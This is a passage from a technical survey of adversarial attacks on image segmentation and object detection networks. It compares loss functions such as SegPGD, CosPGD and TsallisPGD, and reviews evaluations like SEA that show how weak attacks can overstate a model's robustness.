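Suppose an attack has pushed 10 pixels out of 100 to $p = 0.01$ while the other 90 remain at 0.99. The ten wrong pixels contribute 9.9 to the total length and the 90 correct ones contribute 0.9, so a tenth of the pixels account for 92% of the total. Each pixel's influence on the perturbation also depends on how strongly its logits respond to the image, but a correct pixel's logits would have to respond 99 times as strongly as a wrong pixel's to have the same influence.

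An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because it has only one output, a sign step ignores the gradient's length, and the attack ends once the label changes. In segmentation, the gradients from pixels that are already misclassified are added to those from pixels that are still correct. Gu and colleagues recorded each group's share of the loss during attacks and found that the misclassified pixels dominated. The loss can therefore keep growing without any new pixel changing its label, so they judged an attack's progress by the share of misclassified pixels.

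The imbalance exists before the first step, because a typical network already mislabels some pixels of the clean image. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) shows a typical result of this imbalance after 40 steps of PGD. The network labelled almost the whole image as one class that was present in it, so the region belonging to that class was still correct, and the attack made no further progress there.

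### Ignoring the pixels that are already wrong

The simplest remedy is older than this analysis. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation, which drops a pixel from the loss as soon as its label is wrong. For each image, the attack randomly pairs every class with a different one, so that all the dog pixels might receive the label "train". If $A$ is the set of pixels that are still correct, $y_i$ the true class of pixel $i$, $c_i$ its assigned wrong class and $z_i$ its logits, each step follows

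$$r = \sum_{i \in A} \big[\nabla_x z_i(c_i) - \nabla_x z_i(y_i)\big]$$

This is the gradient of a sum of margins. Every pixel in $A$ has the same weight, whether the network gives its label a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, and every other pixel has a weight of zero. The attack rescales $r$ so that its largest entry is half a brightness level, adds it to the image and recomputes $A$. It stops when no correct pixel remains or after 200 steps. The attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, but the perturbations had a root-mean-square size of less than one brightness level.

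On Pascal VOC, the attack reduced the mIoU of a network based on VGG-16, an image classifier, from 65.5% to 4.1%, and needed 54 steps on average. For a network based on the smaller AlexNet, mIoU fell from 48.0% to 4.0% in 32 steps. The perturbation's arrangement mattered more than its size. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the perturbation's rows and columns, the VGG network's mIoU returned to 65.5%.

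The remaining 4% mIoU probably comes from the background class rather than from objects on which the attack failed. Background is one of the 21 classes, and Xie and colleagues left its pixels out of the attack. If its IoU stayed at about 0.85 while the IoU of the other 20 classes fell to zero, mIoU would be 4.0%.

The perturbations transferred mainly between networks with the same architecture. Those made on one VGG network lowered the mIoU of a second VGG network, trained on a different set of images, from 67.1% to 16.4%. Perturbations made on AlexNet lowered the first VGG network's mIoU by less than one percentage point. Xiao and colleagues later saw less transfer, perhaps because their attacks had to produce a particular label map, which is harder.

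#### Dense proposals in object detection

The same attack works on detectors if it treats each proposed box as one of the parts to misclassify. An image with $N$ pixels has on the order of $N^2$ possible boxes, but the detector classifies only the few hundred that its proposal network selects. An attack on only those boxes can fail because the proposal network may select others once the image is altered.

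Xie and colleagues therefore enlarged the set of boxes under attack. They raised the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression in the proposal network from its usual 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the number of boxes from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. The attack kept the boxes that overlapped a real object by more than 0.1 and gave that object's class a confidence above 0.1. Any box the detector selected later was then likely to lie within a few pixels of one the attack had already changed.

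With this dense set, the mean average precision of the VGG version of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 69.1% to 5.9%. A sparser set weakened the attack. Xie and colleagues consider detectors harder to attack than segmentation networks because of the number of possible boxes. Their step counts don't consistently support this, since attacking the VGG detector took 41 steps on average, compared with 54 for the VGG segmentation network.

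### SegPGD shifts the weights over time

Ignoring wrong pixels has a cost. Later steps change the whole image, and nothing in the loss prevents a flipped pixel from returning to its correct label. SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, therefore gives the wrong pixels a weight that grows over the $T$ steps of the attack. At step $t$ it maximises

$$\frac{1-\lambda_t}{N} \sum_{i\,\text{correct}} L_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda_t}{N} \sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} L_i, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

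where $L_i$ is the cross-entropy at pixel $i$. At the first step $\lambda$ is zero and only correct pixels count. At the last it is almost one half, so the attack ends as ordinary PGD on cross-entropy. Gu and colleagues also tried keeping $\lambda$ constant at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and the growing weight worked better than any of these. A logarithmic and an exponential schedule did about as well as the straight line.

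The correction is weaker than the formula suggests, because these weights multiply gradients that already differ by a factor of 99. In a 100-step attack, $\lambda$ is 0.01 at the third step. A flipped pixel at $p = 0.01$ contributes 0.01 × 0.99, the same as a correct pixel at $p = 0.99$, which contributes 0.99 × 0.01. From the fourth step on, the flipped pixel contributes more. It contributes less than a correct pixel at $p = 0.6$ until step 59. SegPGD thus mostly helps the attack with pixels near the decision boundary.

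### CosPGD weights each pixel by its agreement with the label

SegPGD changes a pixel's weight abruptly when its label flips. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that this makes the search unstable, and that it ignores how confident each prediction is. They replace the two weights with the cosine similarity between the network's softmax probabilities at a pixel and its true label, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

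$$\sum_i \cos(p_i, e_{y_i}) \cdot L_i, \qquad \cos(p, e_y) = \frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the vector of probabilities at pixel $i$, and $e_y$ is the label vector. If all the remaining probability is on one wrong class, the cosine is almost 1 at $p_y = 0.99$ and about 0.01 at $p_y = 0.01$. Using the cosine as a fixed weight at each step exactly cancels the 99 to 1 imbalance, because the total weight $p_y(1-p_y)/\sqrt{p_y^2 + (1-p_y)^2}$ is the same for $p_y$ and $1-p_y$.

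However, the published formula places the cosine inside the gradient. If implemented literally, the attack also differentiates the cosine, which falls as the pixel becomes more wrong. With two classes, the product of cosine and cross-entropy is highest at $p \approx 0.42$. An attacker who differentiated the whole product would therefore pull badly misclassified pixels back towards the decision boundary, though not across it.

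Later papers describe the weight differently. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, for example, uses a sigmoid instead of the softmax. The sigmoid squeezes each logit separately into the range from 0 to 1. If a pixel has a logit of 3 for the correct class and 8 for the only other class, the softmax version gives it a weight of 0.007, while the sigmoid version gives it 0.69 and so reduces the pixel's influence far less.

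Over 100 steps on Pascal VOC, Agnihotri and colleagues found that the gradient changed direction less often with CosPGD than with PGD or SegPGD. On DeepLabV3, another common segmentation network, PGD lowered mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. But Gu and colleagues had lowered mIoU to 2.85% on the same architecture with plain PGD, using the same budget, step size and number of steps. Differences between implementations and trained models can therefore be about as large as SegPGD's advantage over PGD in this test.

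CosPGD can also attack models that output numbers rather than labels because, unlike SegPGD, it doesn't need a clear distinction between right and wrong labels. Agnihotri and colleagues tested it on optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames. They tried to make the model predict no motion, and weighted each pixel by 1 minus the cosine similarity to concentrate on pixels that were still far from that target. After 40 steps, CosPGD had brought more pixels close to zero motion than PGD had.

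For such outputs, the formula applies softmax to both the prediction and the target. The softmax of two numbers depends only on their difference, so a predicted motion of five pixels right and five down gives the same vector, (0.5, 0.5), as a target of no motion. The pixel's weight is then zero even though its prediction is far from the target. The experiments suggest that this does not spoil the attack, but cosine similarity measures agreement better for class labels than for motion.

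### Bounded and masked losses

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* tackles the imbalance by replacing cross-entropy. One of its losses is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, applied here to the network's output and the label. It averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from their midpoint:

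$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(e_y \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y)$$

This loss can't exceed $\ln 2$, so no pixel can add an unlimited amount to the total. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{JS}}}{\partial z_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_y \ln\!\frac{1 + p_y}{p_y} \cdot \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\big)$$

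The last factor is the cross-entropy gradient, and the part before it is the pixel's weight. The weight is 0.35 at $p_y = 0.99$ and 0.02 at $p_y = 0.01$, and it approaches zero as the pixel's prediction gets worse. The total gradient is still 6.6 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.99, but this is much better than the ratio of 99 with cross-entropy alone. The weighting is a drawback when training a model, because the model learns little from its worst mistakes. In the paper, adversarial training with the new losses did not improve on cross-entropy.

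The masked cross-entropy loss removes wrong pixels entirely:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k z_k = y\big] \cdot L_{\text{CE}}$$

The loss uses the same mask as Dense Adversary Generation, but it gives more weight to correctly classified pixels near the decision boundary. A pixel at $p = 0.6$ has 40 times the weight of one at $p = 0.99$. The loss is also discontinuous, because a pixel's contribution drops to zero as soon as its predicted label changes.

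Masked cross-entropy is SegPGD with $\lambda$ fixed at zero, up to a constant factor. Gu and colleagues had rejected that setting because flipped pixels became correct again. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, however, masked cross-entropy produced the lowest pixel accuracy of five individual attacks in 11 of 18 settings. Step size may explain the disagreement. Gu and colleagues fixed it at almost a third of the perturbation budget, which can easily undo earlier progress, while the later paper used a version of PGD that sets it automatically.

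The paper also suggests that the best loss depends on the budget. When the budget is large, flipped pixels end up far beyond the decision boundary and the attack can safely ignore them, but when it is small, most flipped pixels are barely misclassified and need some weight in the loss to stay misclassified. The masked loss did best mainly at larger budgets, which fits this explanation.

### TsallisPGD moves the peak

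Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, turn the choice of weight into an adjustable number $q$. Their loss for a pixel whose correct class has probability $p$ is

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

This loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 1 and equals $1 - p$ at $q = 0$. For any $q$ below 1, it cannot exceed $1/(1-q)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-p^{-q}$, while that of cross-entropy is $-1/p$, so the new loss multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p^{1-q}$.

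Since the cross-entropy gradient is roughly proportional to $1-p$, the total weight is roughly $p^{1-q}(1-p)$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $(1-q)/p = 1/(1-p)$, so the weight is highest at

$$p^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The peak is at a probability of 0.75 for $q = -2$, 0.5 for $q = 0$ and one third for $q = 0.5$. For $q = 1$ the peak is at zero, as it is for cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues prove the formula for the lower bound on the gradient, but it also holds exactly for the gradient itself when the probabilities of the wrong classes keep the same proportions.

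The table shows how strongly each loss weights a pixel when there are two classes, so any probability below 0.5 means a wrong label. It leaves out factors that are the same for every pixel and treats the cosine in CosPGD as a fixed weight. Only comparisons within a row matter, because the overall scale doesn't affect a sign step.

| Loss | 0.99 (correct) | 0.6 (correct) | 0.4 (wrong) | 0.01 (wrong) |
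|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Dense Adversary Generation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| CosPGD | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Tsallis, $q = -2$ | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.000001 |
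| Tsallis, $q = 0$ | 0.010 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.010 |

Every loss except Dense Adversary Generation gives a very confident correct pixel much less weight than one near the boundary. Tsallis with $q = -2$ narrows this gap the most, from a factor of 40 to nine.

The best $q$ depends on the perturbation budget. Matyasko and colleagues tried six fixed values on a robust Pascal VOC model, a UPerNet trained on adversarial examples. At a budget of 4/255, $q = 0.5$ gave the lowest pixel accuracy (88.8%) and $q = -3$ the highest (90.0%). At 12/255, $q = -1$ gave the lowest, 31.5%, compared with 52.4% for cross-entropy. An attacker with a small budget can flip only pixels the model is already uncertain about, so targeting the ones it is confident about wastes effort.

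TsallisPGD therefore increases $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. Matyasko and colleagues chose this range from six candidates using separate validation images and used it for every model. The attack ends with plain cross-entropy, as SegPGD does, because by then many pixels are already misclassified and the loss mainly keeps them that way.

### Six losses with the same number of steps

Matyasko and colleagues compared their attack with five others on seven models, with three budgets for each. Every attack ran for 300 steps from one random start, used the same automatic step sizes, and started with a larger budget that shrank in the same way, so the attacks differed mainly in their loss. The table gives the percentage of pixels still classified correctly in some of these tests, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. ADE20K is a collection of varied scenes with 150 classes besides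 the background.

| Model and budget | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | Tsallis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, robust, 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Pascal VOC, robust, 8/255 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Pascal VOC, robust, 12/255 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ADE20K, robust, 12/255 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
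| Cityscapes, undefended, 0.25/255 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Cityscapes, undefended, 1/255 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The choice of loss matters most when the perturbation budget is large enough to flip many pixels but not all of them. On the robust Pascal VOC model at 12/255, cross-entropy leaves 53.1% of pixels correct, over 20 percentage points more than the masked and Tsallis losses. At 4/255, all six results lie between 88.7% and 89.2%, and the masked loss is slightly worse than cross-entropy. On the undefended Cityscapes model, plain cross-entropy at 1/255 already reduces the share of correct pixels from 95.3% to 3.9%, so showing that this model is vulnerable doesn't require a special loss.

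TsallisPGD had the best average rank over the 21 settings, 1.38 for pixel accuracy, compared with 2.43 for the masked loss and 5.95 for cross-entropy. The ranks make its lead over the masked loss look larger than it is. At 12/255 on the Pascal VOC model, the two differ by 0.8 percentage points. When *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* repeated the masked attack three times in that setting, the standard deviation was 0.3 points, so the difference may be real but is small. On a Cityscapes model with an older defence, the masked loss, CosPGD and Jensen-Shannon all did more damage than TsallisPGD at 1/255.

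CosPGD also does much better here than in the earlier paper. On the robust ADE20K model at 12/255, the earlier paper's version, which used a sigmoid, left 19.5% of pixels correct, while Matyasko and colleagues report 3.9%. The search also differed, since the earlier paper used ordinary PGD for the attacks it took from others. But SegPGD's result hardly changed between the two papers, from 5.5% to 5.3%, so the sigmoid is a likely cause of CosPGD's weak result in the earlier test.

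### Only one of these losses targets mIoU

All six losses in the comparison treat pixels the same regardless of class, so attacks that use them try to increase the number of wrong pixels. Multiplying the loss by the mIoU of the whole image, as in Houdini, doesn't change the direction of a step. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* also gives a balanced version of the masked loss that does account for class, using an upper bound on mIoU that splits into per-pixel terms.

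For each class $c$, leaving the false positives out of the denominator can only increase the IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c} \;\le\; \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FN_c} = \frac{TP_c}{N_c}$$

$N_c$ is the number of pixels that truly belong to class $c$, which the attack cannot change. The right-hand side is therefore the accuracy on that class, and averaging over the $C$ classes gives

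$$\mathrm{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{C} \sum_c \frac{TP_c}{N_c}$$

Each correct pixel of class $c$ adds a fixed amount, $1/(C N_c)$, to the bound, so the attack divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the size of its class. It estimates class sizes from the training images to avoid using information from the test set. In the earlier scene with 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, a pedestrian pixel gets nine times the weight of a road pixel.

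Lowering an upper bound on mIoU helps an attacker because mIoU can't exceed it. If the attack relabels all ten pedestrian pixels as road, the bound falls to 0.50 and mIoU to 0.45. But the bound doesn't depend on which wrong label a pixel receives. Relabeling ten road pixels as pedestrian lowers the bound only to 0.94 but mIoU to 0.69, because it also halves the pedestrian IoU. Cross-entropy is also only a surrogate for the accuracy in the bound.

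The balanced loss usually lowers mIoU more than the unbalanced masked loss does, but leaves more pixels correct. On the robust Pascal VOC model at 12/255, it reduced mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the masked loss, but left 36.9% of pixels correct, compared with 31.5%. It produced the lowest mIoU of the five individual attacks in 15 of 18 settings. This advantage disappears when the budget is too small to flip many pixels. At 4/255 on the same model, the balanced loss left an mIoU of 67.4%, the highest of the five.

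Matyasko and colleagues did not compare TsallisPGD with the balanced loss, so its best average rank for mIoU doesn't show that it is the strongest attack on that measure. The two papers share nine settings (three robust models at three budgets), use the same number of steps and report nearly identical results for the unbalanced masked loss. The balanced loss left a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of the nine settings. At 12/255 on the Pascal VOC model, for example, TsallisPGD left an mIoU of 9.7%, three points more than the balanced loss.

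## How poorly adapted attacks overstate robustness

An attack can prove that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. If PGD leaves 40% of the pixels correct, another perturbation within the same budget may leave fewer, so every measured score is an upper bound on the worst-case score. The fullest evidence of how large this gap can be comes from segmentation, where several models kept much of their accuracy in early tests and lost nearly all of it in later ones.

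### An early comparison of segmentation networks

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, describe their study as the first rigorous evaluation of attacks on modern segmentation networks. They tested eight architectures on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, with budgets from 0.25 to 32 brightness levels. Their attacks took either one gradient-sign step or several, and the targeted versions aimed for the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. They set the number of steps with a rule from earlier work on image classifiers, which gave ten steps at a budget of 8. Their main measure was the IoU ratio, the IoU score under attack as a percentage of the clean score.

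Every network lost at least 9% of its score even at a budget of 0.25, a change so small that rounding the pixel values to whole levels usually removes it. Some lost much more than others, and networks built on ResNet, whose layers have shortcut connections, were generally more robust than those built on the older VGG. On Cityscapes, the 1.5 MB E-Net was about as robust as a network of 513 MB. The most robust network was Deeplab v2, which processes each image at three sizes and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. It was more robust than PSPNet, although PSPNet was more accurate on clean images. Arnab and colleagues recommended networks such as Deeplab v2 for safety-critical uses because of their "inherent robustness".

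Matyasko and colleagues write that early attacks, which simply applied PGD to the average pixel loss, created a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. That charge doesn't fit this paper. Arnab and colleagues tested no classifiers, compared segmentation networks only with one another, and noted that none of them did well under the stronger iterative attack. (Shah and colleagues did make such a comparison with classifiers, but for pose models.)

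Arnab and colleagues can be criticized more narrowly for treating a ranking obtained with short attacks as a property of the networks. After a single untargeted step at a budget of 8, the IoU ratio was 53.1% for the full Deeplab v2 and 37.7% for a version that processed the image only at full size. After ten targeted steps, the ratios were 21.5% and 15.5%, so the lead shrank from 15 points to six. For a ResNet version of FCN8, an older network, they report 26.4%, apparently under the same ten-step attack, which would put it ahead of Deeplab v2.

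Their own experiments also show that the ten-step attack missed stronger perturbations. They passed attacked images through a random transformation before Deeplab v2 segmented them, and measured mIoU at a budget of 8:

| Transformation | Attacker ignores it | Attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 47.7 | 19.7 |
| Blur | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| Colour jitter | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| Conversion to grey | 25.2 | 13.6 |
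| None | 15.5 | – |

For the last column, they averaged the gradient over ten random versions of the transformation and treated JPEG compression as the identity function in the backward pass, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3. JPEG compression tripled the score against an attacker who ignored it, but gave little protection against one who allowed for it. Even when no transformation was applied, the perturbations adapted to JPEG lowered the network's mIoU to 11.6%, compared with 15.5% for the ordinary attack. The averaged attack used ten times as many gradients but stayed within the same perturbation budget, so the network was more vulnerable than the ordinary attack showed.

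### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when harmful perturbations exist within the budget but the model's gradients don't lead an attacker to them. The gradients may be zero, too small for the computer to represent, random, or misleading. Arnab and colleagues found unintended gradient masking in CRF-RNN, which adds a conditional random field to the end of the FCN8s network. This final layer makes pixels that are close together or similar in colour more likely to take the same label.

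CRF-RNN kept noticeably more of its score than FCN8s under untargeted attacks. Robustness rose with the network's confidence, which averaged 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8s. Stronger smoothing by CRF-RNN's extra layer didn't make the network more robust, which is evidence against smoothing away the noise as the explanation.

Two further tests showed that the attack was at fault. Single-step perturbations computed on FCN8s alone did more damage to CRF-RNN than perturbations computed through all of CRF-RNN. An attacker who uses the whole model should do at least as well as one who uses part of it, so this result is a sign of masking. The difference between the networks also nearly disappeared in targeted attacks. The loss for an unlikely label starts high, so it provides a strong gradient even when the network is confident.

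Arnab and colleagues attribute the gradient masking to the small gradients of confident predictions. Small gradients alone can't explain it, because their attacks step in the direction of the gradient's sign, which doesn't depend on its overall size. The gradients of confident pixels may have rounded to zero, or a few uncertain pixels may have dominated the summed gradient.

Another warning sign is a single-step attack that outperforms an iterative one, since the iterative attack can reach everything the single step can. Arnab and colleagues saw this on Cityscapes at large perturbation budgets and suspected that a property of the dataset was the cause. Poor tuning of the iterative attack is at least as plausible, although the two attacks also had different goals, with one seeking any wrong label and the other the least likely label.

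Raising the perturbation budget is another way to check whether an attack works. An attacker who can change each pixel by half its range can turn any image a uniform grey, so if a model still seems accurate at that budget, the attack has failed and the result is not evidence of robustness.

### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* describes the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which Croce, Singh and Hein designed to test segmentation models more reliably. SEA attacks each image three times, once with each of three losses: Jensen-Shannon, masked cross-entropy and balanced masked cross-entropy. The first two are meant to lower pixel accuracy and the third to lower mIoU. Each attack runs for 300 steps with automatic step sizes, or 900 steps per image.

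In early experiments, the search sometimes got stuck whichever loss it used. Larger perturbation budgets still reduced accuracy to zero, so Croce and colleagues concluded that the gradients were useful and the search needed improving. SEA therefore spends its first 90 steps at twice the permitted budget, the next 90 at one and a half times, and the last 120 at the permitted budget. Each time the budget shrinks, SEA projects the current perturbation onto the smaller budget and continues from there. For the same number of steps, this schedule almost always produced a stronger attack than a constant budget or three separate restarts. Increasing the number of steps to 500 brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation.

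SEA then takes the worst case across the three attacks. For pixel accuracy, for each image it keeps the attack that leaves the fewest correct pixels. This doesn't work for mIoU over a whole test set, because the most damaging attack for one image depends on the results for the others.

Take two images with 100 dog pixels each. In the first, attack A leaves 30 dog pixels correct, while attack B leaves 40 correct but also labels 60 other pixels as dog. In that image alone, the dog IoU is 30/100 = 0.30 with A and 40/160 = 0.25 with B, so B seems better. Over both images, the dog IoU is:

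| Result in the second image | A on the first image | B on the first image |
|---|---|---|
| No dog pixel correct | 30/200 = 0.150 | 40/260 = 0.154 |
| 90 dog pixels correct | 120/200 = 0.60 | 130/260 = 0.50 |

Because mIoU is computed over the whole test set, the best attack for one image can depend on the attacks chosen for the others. Trying every combination would take far too long, so SEA uses a greedy search. It starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU, then goes through the images in random order and switches to another attack wherever that lowers the overall mIoU. It repeats this until nothing improves, usually after five to ten rounds. The search can miss the best combination, in which case the reported mIoU is slightly too high.

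### Adversarial training before and after stronger tests

Most of the models that SEA tested had been through adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers. It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. With $k$ attack steps, it takes $k+1$ times as much computation as standard training. A weak attack during training can produce a model that resists only weak attacks.

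DDC-AT is an early adversarial training method for segmentation that trains on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. The table shows the mIoU of a PSPNet model trained with it, on Pascal VOC at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ten-step results come from *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which collected them from earlier papers. The other results come from Croce and colleagues.

| Attack | Steps | mIoU |
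|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0 |
| PGD without a random start | 10 | 26.9 |
| SegPGD | 10 | 25.4 |
| CosPGD | 10 | 23.0 |
| CosPGD | 300 | 3.2 |
| SegPGD | 300 | 1.3 |
| SEA | 3 × 300 | 0.0 |

With ten steps, changing the loss lowered mIoU by at most four points. Running SegPGD for 300 steps instead of ten lowered it by 24 points. Most of this model's apparent robustness came from stopping the attack too early, and the choice of loss mattered much less. Even at a budget of 2/255, the model classified only 0.2% of pixels correctly under SEA.

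Croce and colleagues also trained models of their own. They started from an image classifier that was already adversarially trained, and then used five PGD steps on ordinary cross-entropy with a budget of 4/255. SEA gave these results, with pixel accuracy first and mIoU second:

| Budget | UPerNet, Pascal VOC | UPerNet, ADE20K | Segmenter, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.7 / 75.2 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 69.1 / 28.7 |
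| 4/255 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 55.3 / 14.9 |
| 8/255 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 26.4 / 4.9 | 33.3 / 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 3.1 / 0.4 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

Starting from a robust classifier helped a lot when training was short. With two attack steps and 50 passes through the Pascal VOC training data, a UPerNet that started from an ordinary classifier kept 2.6% pixel accuracy at 4/255, while one that started from a robust classifier kept 86.7%. The model that started from an ordinary classifier needed 300 passes to reach a similar level.

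For the robust Pascal VOC model, attack strength matters mainly at large budgets. At 4/255, SegPGD and SEA gave almost the same accuracy. At 12/255, SegPGD left 45.3% of pixels correct, 17 points more than SEA. The newer TsallisPGD came within three points of SEA at 12/255 but did not beat it, though SEA used three times as many steps. This makes it less likely that the model's remaining robustness is due only to weak attacks.

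### Large objects survive better than small ones

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) tested 22 supposedly robust models with ten attacks each, at a budget of 8/255, and kept the most harmful result for each image. Four of the attacks came from an earlier version of SEA. Two were their own and run the Adam optimiser on cross-entropy or cosine similarity. The other four, including two versions of Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), look for the smallest perturbation that works.

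All the models trained on half clean and half adversarial images fell to a pixel accuracy of 0.51% or less. One was a PSPNet trained with SegPGD. Gu and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 17.0% for such a model on Pascal VOC after 100 steps of SegPGD, but Halmosi and colleagues measured 0.02%. They trained their own copy because the original weights were not public, so the two models may differ.

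Training only on adversarial images helped, but the improvement was partly misleading. With SegPGD, the resulting PSPNet kept 46.2% of all pixels correct on Pascal VOC under attack, but only 9.1% of object pixels. Background accounts for 74% of the pixels in the validation set, so a program that labelled every pixel as background would score 74% under any attack. Halmosi and colleagues tested two models from Croce and colleagues, and the larger one scored 70.6%. It also kept 55.5% of object pixels correct, which is better evidence of robustness than its overall score.

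For the smaller of the two, the ten attacks left an mIoU of 32.8% over the whole dataset, close to the 34.6% that SEA had found, though the image sizes differed slightly. Halmosi and colleagues also calculated mIoU for each image and averaged the results. This average fell from 74.1% on clean images to 13.2% under attack. The 13.2% is much lower than the 32.8% mainly because mIoU was calculated differently, not because the attacks were stronger.

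Suppose one image contains a bird of 9,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels. If an attack erases the small bird from the model's prediction and leaves the large one intact, the bird IoU with pixels pooled across both images is 9,000/9,100, or 0.99. The average of the two images' IoUs is 0.50.

Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the models of Croce and colleagues protect large objects at the expense of small ones. The PSPNet trained only on SegPGD examples had almost the same image-wise mIoU under attack, 13.3%, but only 5.9% over the whole dataset. Their pictures support this explanation, since small birds disappear completely and a large one mostly survives. The averages alone are weaker evidence, because a few stray pixels of an absent class, like the bicycle pixel in the earlier road scene, may also lower an image's mIoU sharply. Reporting results by object size would test the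 bias more directly.

The strongest attack also varied from model to model. The next table gives image-wise mIoU for three DeepLabV3 models on Cityscapes:

| Attack | DDC-AT | PGD training, adversarial images only | SegPGD training, adversarial images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| DAG, smaller steps | 45.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| Cross-entropy with Adam | 1.1 | 20.7 | 23.1 |
| Cosine similarity with Adam | 0.6 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
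| Jensen-Shannon | 0.7 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1.0 | 18.1 | 26.2 |
| Worst of all ten | 0.02 | 15.9 | 21.8 |

Testing DDC-AT only with DAG would have made it look robust. Halmosi and colleagues clipped DAG's perturbations to the budget after the search, which may have removed the parts that fooled the model. On the last model, plain cross-entropy with Adam was the strongest single attack, stronger than attacks that used losses designed for segmentation. Taking the model's worst result on each image across all the attacks therefore gives a better estimate of robustness than choosing one attack in advance.

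### Testing many models with short attacks

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* covers far more models but tests each one less thoroughly. It contains 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. It attacks the segmentation models with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 steps and ranks each model by its lowest mIoU under the three attacks. It attacks the detectors using PGD with and without a random start. The benchmark also measures performance under ordinary image corruptions such as blur and fog.

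At an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, so the benchmark couldn't rank them. Under an $L_2$ limit, models that were more accurate on clean images also tended to resist attacks better. The paper gives this $L_2$ limit as 64 in some places and 8/255 in others, which makes the result hard to compare with other studies. For detectors, accuracy on clean images was at most weakly related to robustness against attacks, but strongly related to robustness against corruptions. Models with transformer backbones handled corruptions better in both segmentation and detection.

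The benchmark also came close to overstating one model's robustness. Mask2Former, a transformer-based segmentation model, seemed slightly more robust than the others under 20 steps of PGD. It doesn't provide a separate loss for each pixel, so SegPGD and CosPGD couldn't run on it without substantial changes. In a further test with 40 steps of PGD at the smaller budget of 2/255, Mask2Former's mIoU on ADE20K fell to 0.35%, while SegFormer, another transformer-based model, kept 3.8%. The paper concludes that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack".

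This case weakens the paper's argument that generic attacks are acceptable for detectors because only the models' relative performance matters. If an attack suits some architectures better than others, the ranking can be wrong too. The paper does acknowledge that its generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection.

### What gradient attacks can miss

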